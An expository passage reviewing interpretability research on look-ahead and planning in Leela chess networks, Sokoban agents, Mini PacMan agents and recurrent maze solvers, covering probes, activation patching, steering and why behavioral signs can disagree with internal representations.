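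### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles Leela gets wrong because they saw no reason to expect it to represent the winning line in those. Sandmann and colleagues studied these puzzles and found that the network often reaches the right move partway through its layers but then outputs a different one.

Researchers used the *logit lens*, which shows what move the network would make if it stopped early. To read layer 8, for example, they ran the network normally through that layer, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, and passed the result to the policy output. Repeating this for each layer gives a probability for every legal move at every layer.

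Each layer, numbered 0 to 14, was generally stronger than the one before when it played chess on its own. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5, but only to 1117 by layer 11. It then jumped to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at the output. The jump begins at about the depth where attention head L12H12 brings information about the third move back to the first. Look-ahead may partly explain the jump, but the last layers do many other things too.

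Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the winning move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. They used nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the winning side's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

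In one of them, Black can force mate by giving up the queen with a capture on b1 and then moving a rook to a1. The capture is the top choice from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability is 57%. At the output it falls to 35.99%, just behind a losing pawn move at 36.12%.

*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) has changed a good deal since it first appeared in August 2025, and it now has a new title. The first version's abstract described discarded solutions as a sign that the network doesn't refine its answer smoothly, and didn't mention look-ahead. The current version examines whether look-ahead has failed in these puzzles or whether something else outweighs it.

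### Whether look-ahead still runs in forgotten puzzles

Forgotten solutions may come from a preference for captures and checks rather than from look-ahead. Leela's early layers tend to favor captures, and somewhat later ones favor checks. In the forgotten puzzles, 78% of the winning moves are captures and 77% are checks. An earlier layer could therefore pick the winning move just because it is a capture or a check, and a later layer could drop it when that preference weakens.

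This is unlikely for most forgotten puzzles, because in 63% of them the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step and loses first place only in the final feed-forward network.

Sandmann and colleagues also repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use for this test. The criterion was that the patch had to lower the log odds by more than 95% of patches to random squares did. The probe was less accurate than on solved puzzles, but not by much:

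| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Chance of winning predicted at the start | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Chance of winning predicted after the right move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

For forgotten puzzles, the researchers had to give the probe the correct first move because the network chose the wrong one. The probe therefore shows that the network has information about how the winning line continues, given the line's first move.

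To test whether look-ahead had made the winning move the policy's top choice, the researchers cut the path through L12H12 and read the policy at layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move was still the top choice at that layer. They then also cut a similar path through another head, L13H3.

| What they cut | Winning move lost the top spot |
|---|---|
| Third-to-first weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
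| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Third-to-first weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

So look-ahead was necessary for the intermediate solution in a large minority of these puzzles. The share could be higher, since the information may also travel by other routes. But in more than half, the winning move remained the top-ranked move after both cuts, and heuristics alone could have kept it there. The evidence strongly supports the claim that look-ahead "operates normally" for the group as a whole, but it doesn't establish that every forgotten solution came from look-ahead.

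The win predictions in the first table also make it less clear that the network had fully worked out a forced win. If it had, its value output should be high, yet on average it gives forgotten positions only a 21.6% chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues answer that the value output learns to predict the results of games played by this kind of network, so it should be low where the policy is likely to miss the win. That is reasonable, but we would also expect a low figure if the network represented the winning line but not the fact that it wins.

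### Why the winning move loses its place

The moves that replace forgotten solutions are mostly quiet ones, neither captures nor checks, while 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the last layers favor safe play. To measure this, they took concepts such as king safety from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)],$$

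where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$, and $c(s_m)$ and $c(s)$ are the values of the concept after and before the move. The result is how much the concept would change on average if layer $\ell$ chose the move. Early and middle layers favored threats against the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction, calculated from ordinary games rather than puzzles, that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before, while random directions helped much less.

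This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the push simply uncovers a solution the network had already found, because the network also solved 34% of the puzzles whose solution was never its top choice at any layer. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making any network more aggressive should help it solve some of them.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned the right answer if these positions had come up in training. Its caution seems to come from learning that sacrifices are usually bad, which is true in most games, and applying this where it's false.

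### What a wrong move says about look-ahead

The forgotten puzzles show that a failed puzzle is not reliable evidence that the network didn't look far enough ahead. It may have chosen the wrong move because it didn't look ahead at all, because it followed the wrong line, or because it represented the right line but gave more weight to something else. A puzzle score can therefore underestimate how often a network looks ahead. It can also overestimate this when heuristics find the right move.

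Some of the missing information is available without examining the network's internals, because the network outputs a full list of move probabilities and a puzzle score uses only the top one. In the queen sacrifice example, the winning move's probability was 0.13 percentage points below that of the top move. Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71% of the puzzles that Leela's released Chessformer fails, the winning move is its second choice. After their further training, the network solved only additional puzzles that had been near misses like these, and none in which the winning move had started below about 5%. Ranking the winning move second is only a hint of look-ahead, though, since a heuristic can produce the same ranking as easily.

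Changing a position can show that a network's first answer was a poor guide to what it could work out. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a position in which White's queen can give checkmate at once, but BT4 gives that move a probability of only 28.8% and gives a pawn capture a higher one. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that was irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. They got almost the same result by leaving the pawn on the board and switching off the feature that detects it. They traced the error to too much weight on defense. A mate in one needs hardly any look-ahead, but the same test would work on longer puzzles.

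## Where behavior and internals disagree

A network can look ahead in a chess puzzle and still fail it, so wrong moves are weak evidence that a network doesn't plan. In Sokoban, the main behavioral sign of planning is better performance when the network gets extra thinking steps. This sign would mislead researchers if a network had a plan but improved little with extra steps, or if it improved a lot without having a plan.

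### Plans in networks that gain little

Researchers have looked for plans in several Sokoban networks besides DRC(3,3):

| Network | Extra medium levels solved with thinking steps | Plan decoded by probes | Editing the plan changes behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 4.7% | yes | yes |
| DRC(9,1) | 5.3% | yes | yes |
| DRC(1,1) | similar to DRC(3,3) | yes, but weaker far ahead | no result reported |
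| DRC(1,9) | 0.8% | yes | yes |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | test can't work | yes | yes |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | test can't work | yes | no result reported |

Bush and colleagues trained DRC(9,1), DRC(1,9) and the larger ResNet. The figures for DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and the smaller ResNet come from Taufeeque and colleagues.

DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) both make nine layer passes for each move, but DRC(9,1) has nine different layers while DRC(1,9) reuses a single one. After 100 million training steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen unfiltered levels and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. Five thinking steps give each network the same number of extra layer passes, yet DRC(9,1) gained more than six times as much from them as DRC(1,9) did.

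The gain of 0.8% may not be real. Bush and colleagues tested their main agent on 1,000 medium levels, and 0.8% of that many is eight levels. In the larger test of DRC(3,3), thinking steps changed the result on 9.1% of levels, for better or worse. If they changed DRC(1,9)'s results as often, about 91 levels in 1,000 would have a different result, and chance alone would typically produce a net difference of around $\sqrt{91} \approx 9.5$ levels. A researcher who saw only this result could reasonably conclude that thinking steps don't help DRC(1,9).

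But the network has a plan. One-square probes on its activations predicted the agent's movements and box pushes much better than probes on the raw board. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, interventions very reliably steered the agent onto the longer path. They worked less often in the Box-Shortcut levels, but still much more often than interventions with random weights.

DRC(1,9) probably gains little from thinking steps because its nine ticks per move already give it most of the time it can use. DRC(1,1), which also has one layer, does benefit from thinking steps. It makes one tick per step, so it would need eight thinking steps before a move to match DRC(1,9). The two networks come from different training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, the gain from thinking steps measures how unfinished a plan is when the agent has to move, and a network that finishes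 planning early will show no gain.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the plans decoded from DRC(1,9) kept getting better at predicting the agent's actions over the 45 ticks of five thinking steps. The agent still rarely solved a level it would otherwise have failed, so a weak network can settle more firmly on a plan that doesn't work.

In DRC(9,1), probes found the agent's route clearly only in layers 8 and 9, and the box routes only in layers 6 to 8. Edits to the box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network settles the box routes at layer 6 and later layers mostly carry them forward. A researcher who had edited only layer 8 could have concluded that the plan had little effect on the network's moves.

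### Plans in networks without memory

The ResNets have no memory, so thinking steps can't help them and their plans have to form within a single pass. In the 24-block ResNet, one-square probes for box pushes improved up to about layer 10, and those for the agent's movement improved up to about layer 16. This order suggests that the network works out the box routes first and then the agent's path. By layer 10, the decoded box plan solved two of four example levels and was still wrong in the other two.

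The 9-block ResNet's plan seems to span several layers. The best single-layer probe reached an F1 score of 63.9 out of 100, while the probe on all layers together reached 84.5.

The causal evidence is weaker for the ResNets than for the DRCs. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their ResNet's plan as causal, but they report only probe results for it. Bush and colleagues steered theirs, and the edits worked very well at the first layer, even though the probes were less accurate there than at later layers. They suggest that the network drafts a plan in the first layer and refines it afterward. But the first layer is also closest to the picture of the level, so the concern that the "never" weights act like a wall is more serious here than for the DRC.

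All three networks with little or no gain had plan representations. Only DRC(1,9) counts as a miss, though, because the test can't work on a ResNet. This one case shows that a small gain doesn't rule out a plan, but not how often the test misses one.

### Mini PacMan

All of these networks play Sokoban, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a 13 by 13 maze while ghosts chase it. Eating a power pill makes the ghosts flee for 20 turns, during which the agent can eat them.

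Probing for the direction from which the agent will next enter each square had worked in Sokoban but worked poorly here. After some experimentation, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. To predict the direction as well, probes had to read a 3 by 3 patch, so it isn't clear whether the network stores directions at single squares or only across several of them.

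The decoded squares usually formed connected paths, often leading to a pill or an edible ghost. The paths grew over time, and the network seemed to change large parts of them and consider several at once. The scores were fairly low, possibly because the agent plans as far as its next target rather than a fixed number of steps ahead.

These results are preliminary, and they don't test the behavioral clue, because the researchers reported neither a thinking-time test nor an intervention for this agent. An agent that simply headed for the nearest food would also be fairly predictable over 16 steps. The researchers could run a thinking-time test by freezing the ghosts while the agent waited. Pacing would be a less useful clue than in Sokoban, since the ghosts keep moving while the agent walks in a loop. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) examines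 implicit planning by model-free agents in open-ended environments, which are further from grid puzzles.

### Maze networks that improve with more time

A gain without a plan would be the more serious problem for the clue. The best-studied candidates are the recurrent networks that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained to solve mazes. The input is a picture of a maze with a start and a target, and the output is a second picture with the path between them marked. If $p$ turns the maze $x$ into activations, $r$ is a block of layers and $h$ produces the output, then $m$ iterations compute

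$$f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x))).$$

The best version also feeds the original maze into the block at every iteration, much as the DRC feeds the encoded picture into each layer at every tick.

Training used 9 by 9 mazes and at most 30 iterations. With more iterations, the networks solved 97% of 59 by 59 mazes and 74% of 201 by 201 mazes. Most failures on the largest mazes were due to a single wrong pixel (20 of the 100 outputs). Ordinary feedforward networks solved none of the 59 by 59 mazes. Judged by behavior alone, this is a more impressive gain from extra time than any Sokoban agent has shown.

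Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, asked what algorithm one of these networks had learned. They suspected *dead-end filling*, which repeatedly fills in any open square with only one open neighbor, except the start and the target. In a maze without loops, only the path is left. In a maze with a loop, the loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in the answer:

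```
Maze         Filled       One wall removed
#########    #########    #########
#S      #    #S......#    #S......#
### # # #    ###x#x#.#    ###.#.#.#
#   # # #    #xxx#x#.#    #...#.#.#
# ### # #    #x###x#.#    #.###.#.#
#  #  #T#    #xx#xx#T#    #.....#T#
#########    #########    #########
```

An `x` marks a filled square and a dot marks a square that stays in the answer. The two side passages in the first maze are dead ends, so the method fills them both in. Removing the wall between them joins them into a loop, so the method can no longer fill in anything.

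The network made the same mistake as dead-end filling. Their outputs matched on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where both were wrong. On mazes with loops, running the network for more than 30 iterations didn't help.

The network's errors are better evidence of which algorithm it runs than its improvement with more time, because many algorithms improve that way but few leave an entire loop in the answer. A similar test for Sokoban would use levels on which two candidate algorithms make different mistakes.

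Even so, a close match in outputs doesn't establish that the network uses the same algorithm. Dead-end filling works just as well when the start has several open neighbors, but the network's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% when Knutson and colleagues allowed such starts. They conclude that it learned the method only approximately. New networks trained partly on mazes with loops were more accurate on mazes overall but generalized less well to larger ones, and the researchers couldn't identify the algorithm these networks used.

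### Whether filling dead ends is planning

The maze network would do well on the behaviorist tests that Guez and colleagues proposed, since it handles new layouts and improves with more time. It also outputs a route that someone could follow, which is a plan in the everyday sense.

The maze network doesn't do look-ahead or search, though. It never makes a move, so it has no current choice that a represented future move could influence. Dead-end filling applies a local rule to the maze until one route is left, without ever proposing a route and checking where it leads. The DRC's algorithm also weakens paths backward from dead ends, but the DRC first extends candidate paths and then pushes boxes along the ones that survive.

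The maze networks are therefore an ambiguous counterexample, with a gain and a route but no search. A simpler task from the same paper is clearer. Bansal and colleagues trained networks to compute running sums of a string of bits, where each output bit is

$$y_i = (x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_i) \bmod 2.$$

In the prefix-sum task, each output bit is the parity of the input bits up to that position, so 1011 becomes 1101. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations. The networks need extra time on long strings even though the task has no moves, goals or routes to plan. A gain from extra time shows that a network computes in many steps and keeps intermediate results, but not what it is computing.

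Unlike the DRC, these networks learned from correct answers. Researchers also trained the best ones to continue from partly finished solutions, so that every further iteration would be useful. Nobody trained the DRC to use thinking steps, so its gain from them is more surprising. No one has yet found a game-playing agent that benefits from extra thinking time but has no internal plan.

The same experiments suggest another way a network could plan without showing the clue. Some networks became much worse when they ran for too long without a fresh copy of the problem at each iteration, which Bansal and colleagues call *overthinking*. A network with a good method can thus lose accuracy with extra time because its memory deteriorates. The DRC also occasionally gets worse with more time. Taufeeque and colleagues show a human-designed level that it solves with up to 16 thinking steps but fails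 with 32 or more.

A related mismatch occurs in agents with a built-in model for predicting the future. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They fed each model a recorded series of actions and compared the internal states it predicted with the states it computed from what actually happened. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The parts that choose actions and estimate rewards may compensate for the bad predictions. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent predicts accurately, even when it has a model for doing so.

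### Agents chosen because they seemed to plan

The agreement between behavior and internals in DRC(3,3) also looks stronger than it is because researchers chose a network already known for planning-like behavior. Bush and colleagues write that DRC agents' planning-like behavior motivated their work, and they confirmed that their own agent benefited from thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues chose the best network from the 2019 paper, which was already known for the same behavior.

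Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out. The odds that an agent has a plan, given that it gains from extra time, are

$$\frac{P(\text{plan} \mid \text{gain})}{P(\text{no plan} \mid \text{gain})} = \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{plan})}{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{no plan})} \times \frac{P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{no plan})}.$$

The gain from extra thinking time is a good sign of planning only if the first fraction on the right is large. To estimate its denominator, researchers need agents that don't form plans, but every Sokoban network in the table forms them. The results would look the same if the gain were an excellent sign of planning or if almost every network that plays Sokoban well formed plans, whether or not it gained from extra time. DRC(1,9) and the ResNets favor the second explanation. If it is correct, researchers could have predicted the plans from the solve rates alone, and the thinking-time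 test would have added little.

Knowing the behavior beforehand also gives researchers a reason to keep looking until they find something. In Mini PacMan, the first label failed and a later one worked. Trying another label is a normal way to explore a network, but it means the prediction that the network contains a plan could hardly have failed.

This casts little doubt on the plans in DRC(3,3). Researchers who expected a plan could have chosen a probe that favored finding one, but their expectations couldn't have made the agent leave a corridor open. Bush and colleagues also reported that their probes for a list of upcoming actions performed poorly. The selection problem does weaken the conclusion that the same behavior in a new agent would reliably indicate a plan.

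A fair test would start with many trained agents, including some that play well but don't improve with extra time and some that play badly. One team would predict from behavior which agents have plans, and another would examine the activations without knowing the predictions. The flat LSTM that gained nothing from thinking steps in 2019 would be a good agent to include.

### Two tests with less hindsight

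Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came close to part of such a test before anyone had published a decoded DRC plan. They classified their Sokoban agents in advance. They labeled MuZero and Thinker explicit planners because both plan with a learned model of the game, and they labeled the DRC an implicit planner because of its behavior. Their non-planner was a convolutional agent without memory, which they call IMPALA after its training method. They expected activations to predict future actions better in the implicit planner than in the non-planner.

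For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Giving this network MuZero's plan raised its accuracy from 40% to 87%. Giving it the agent's activations helped only moderately for both DRC and IMPALA. Neither agent's activations were clearly more informative, even though the two had been sorted into different groups by their behavior.

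Chung and colleagues left open whether the activations contained plans or were just easier to learn from than the raw board. Later work makes the result less puzzling. Like the IMPALA agent, both ResNets in the table are convolutional networks without memory, trained by the same method, and both have plan representations. The IMPALA agent may have had a plan too, in which case "non-planning" was the wrong label. The test's target was also a list of actions, whereas the DRC stores its plan square by square. Finally, the agents had trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as many as the DRC(3,3) that Bush's team later examined.

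Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, reduced hindsight further by having AI systems investigate. In their research environment, Station, they gave six AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. The AI agents had no internet access and were not given the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 points, and the AI agents' reports recovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%) over three runs. The AI agents did best at finding representations of future moves and worse on interventions and on how the plan develops. They missed that routes grow from both ends.

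This replication is useful because investigators without the answers found much of the same plan. But it isn't a blind test of the behavioral clue, because the question suggested a plan and Du and Chung chose a network known to have one. The language models may also have seen the 2025 paper in training. Memory alone can't explain the result, though, because another research system, AI Scientist-v2, ran on the same language models and recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the points, depending on the model.

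Du and Chung attribute the other systems' poor results to unsuitable probe targets chosen early on, which hampered later work on how the plan forms and whether it can be changed. These systems missed most of the evidence for the network's plan, even though that plan was already well documented. If researchers do find no plan inside an agent that benefits from extra time, they will need to try several kinds of probe before concluding that the behavior was a false alarm.
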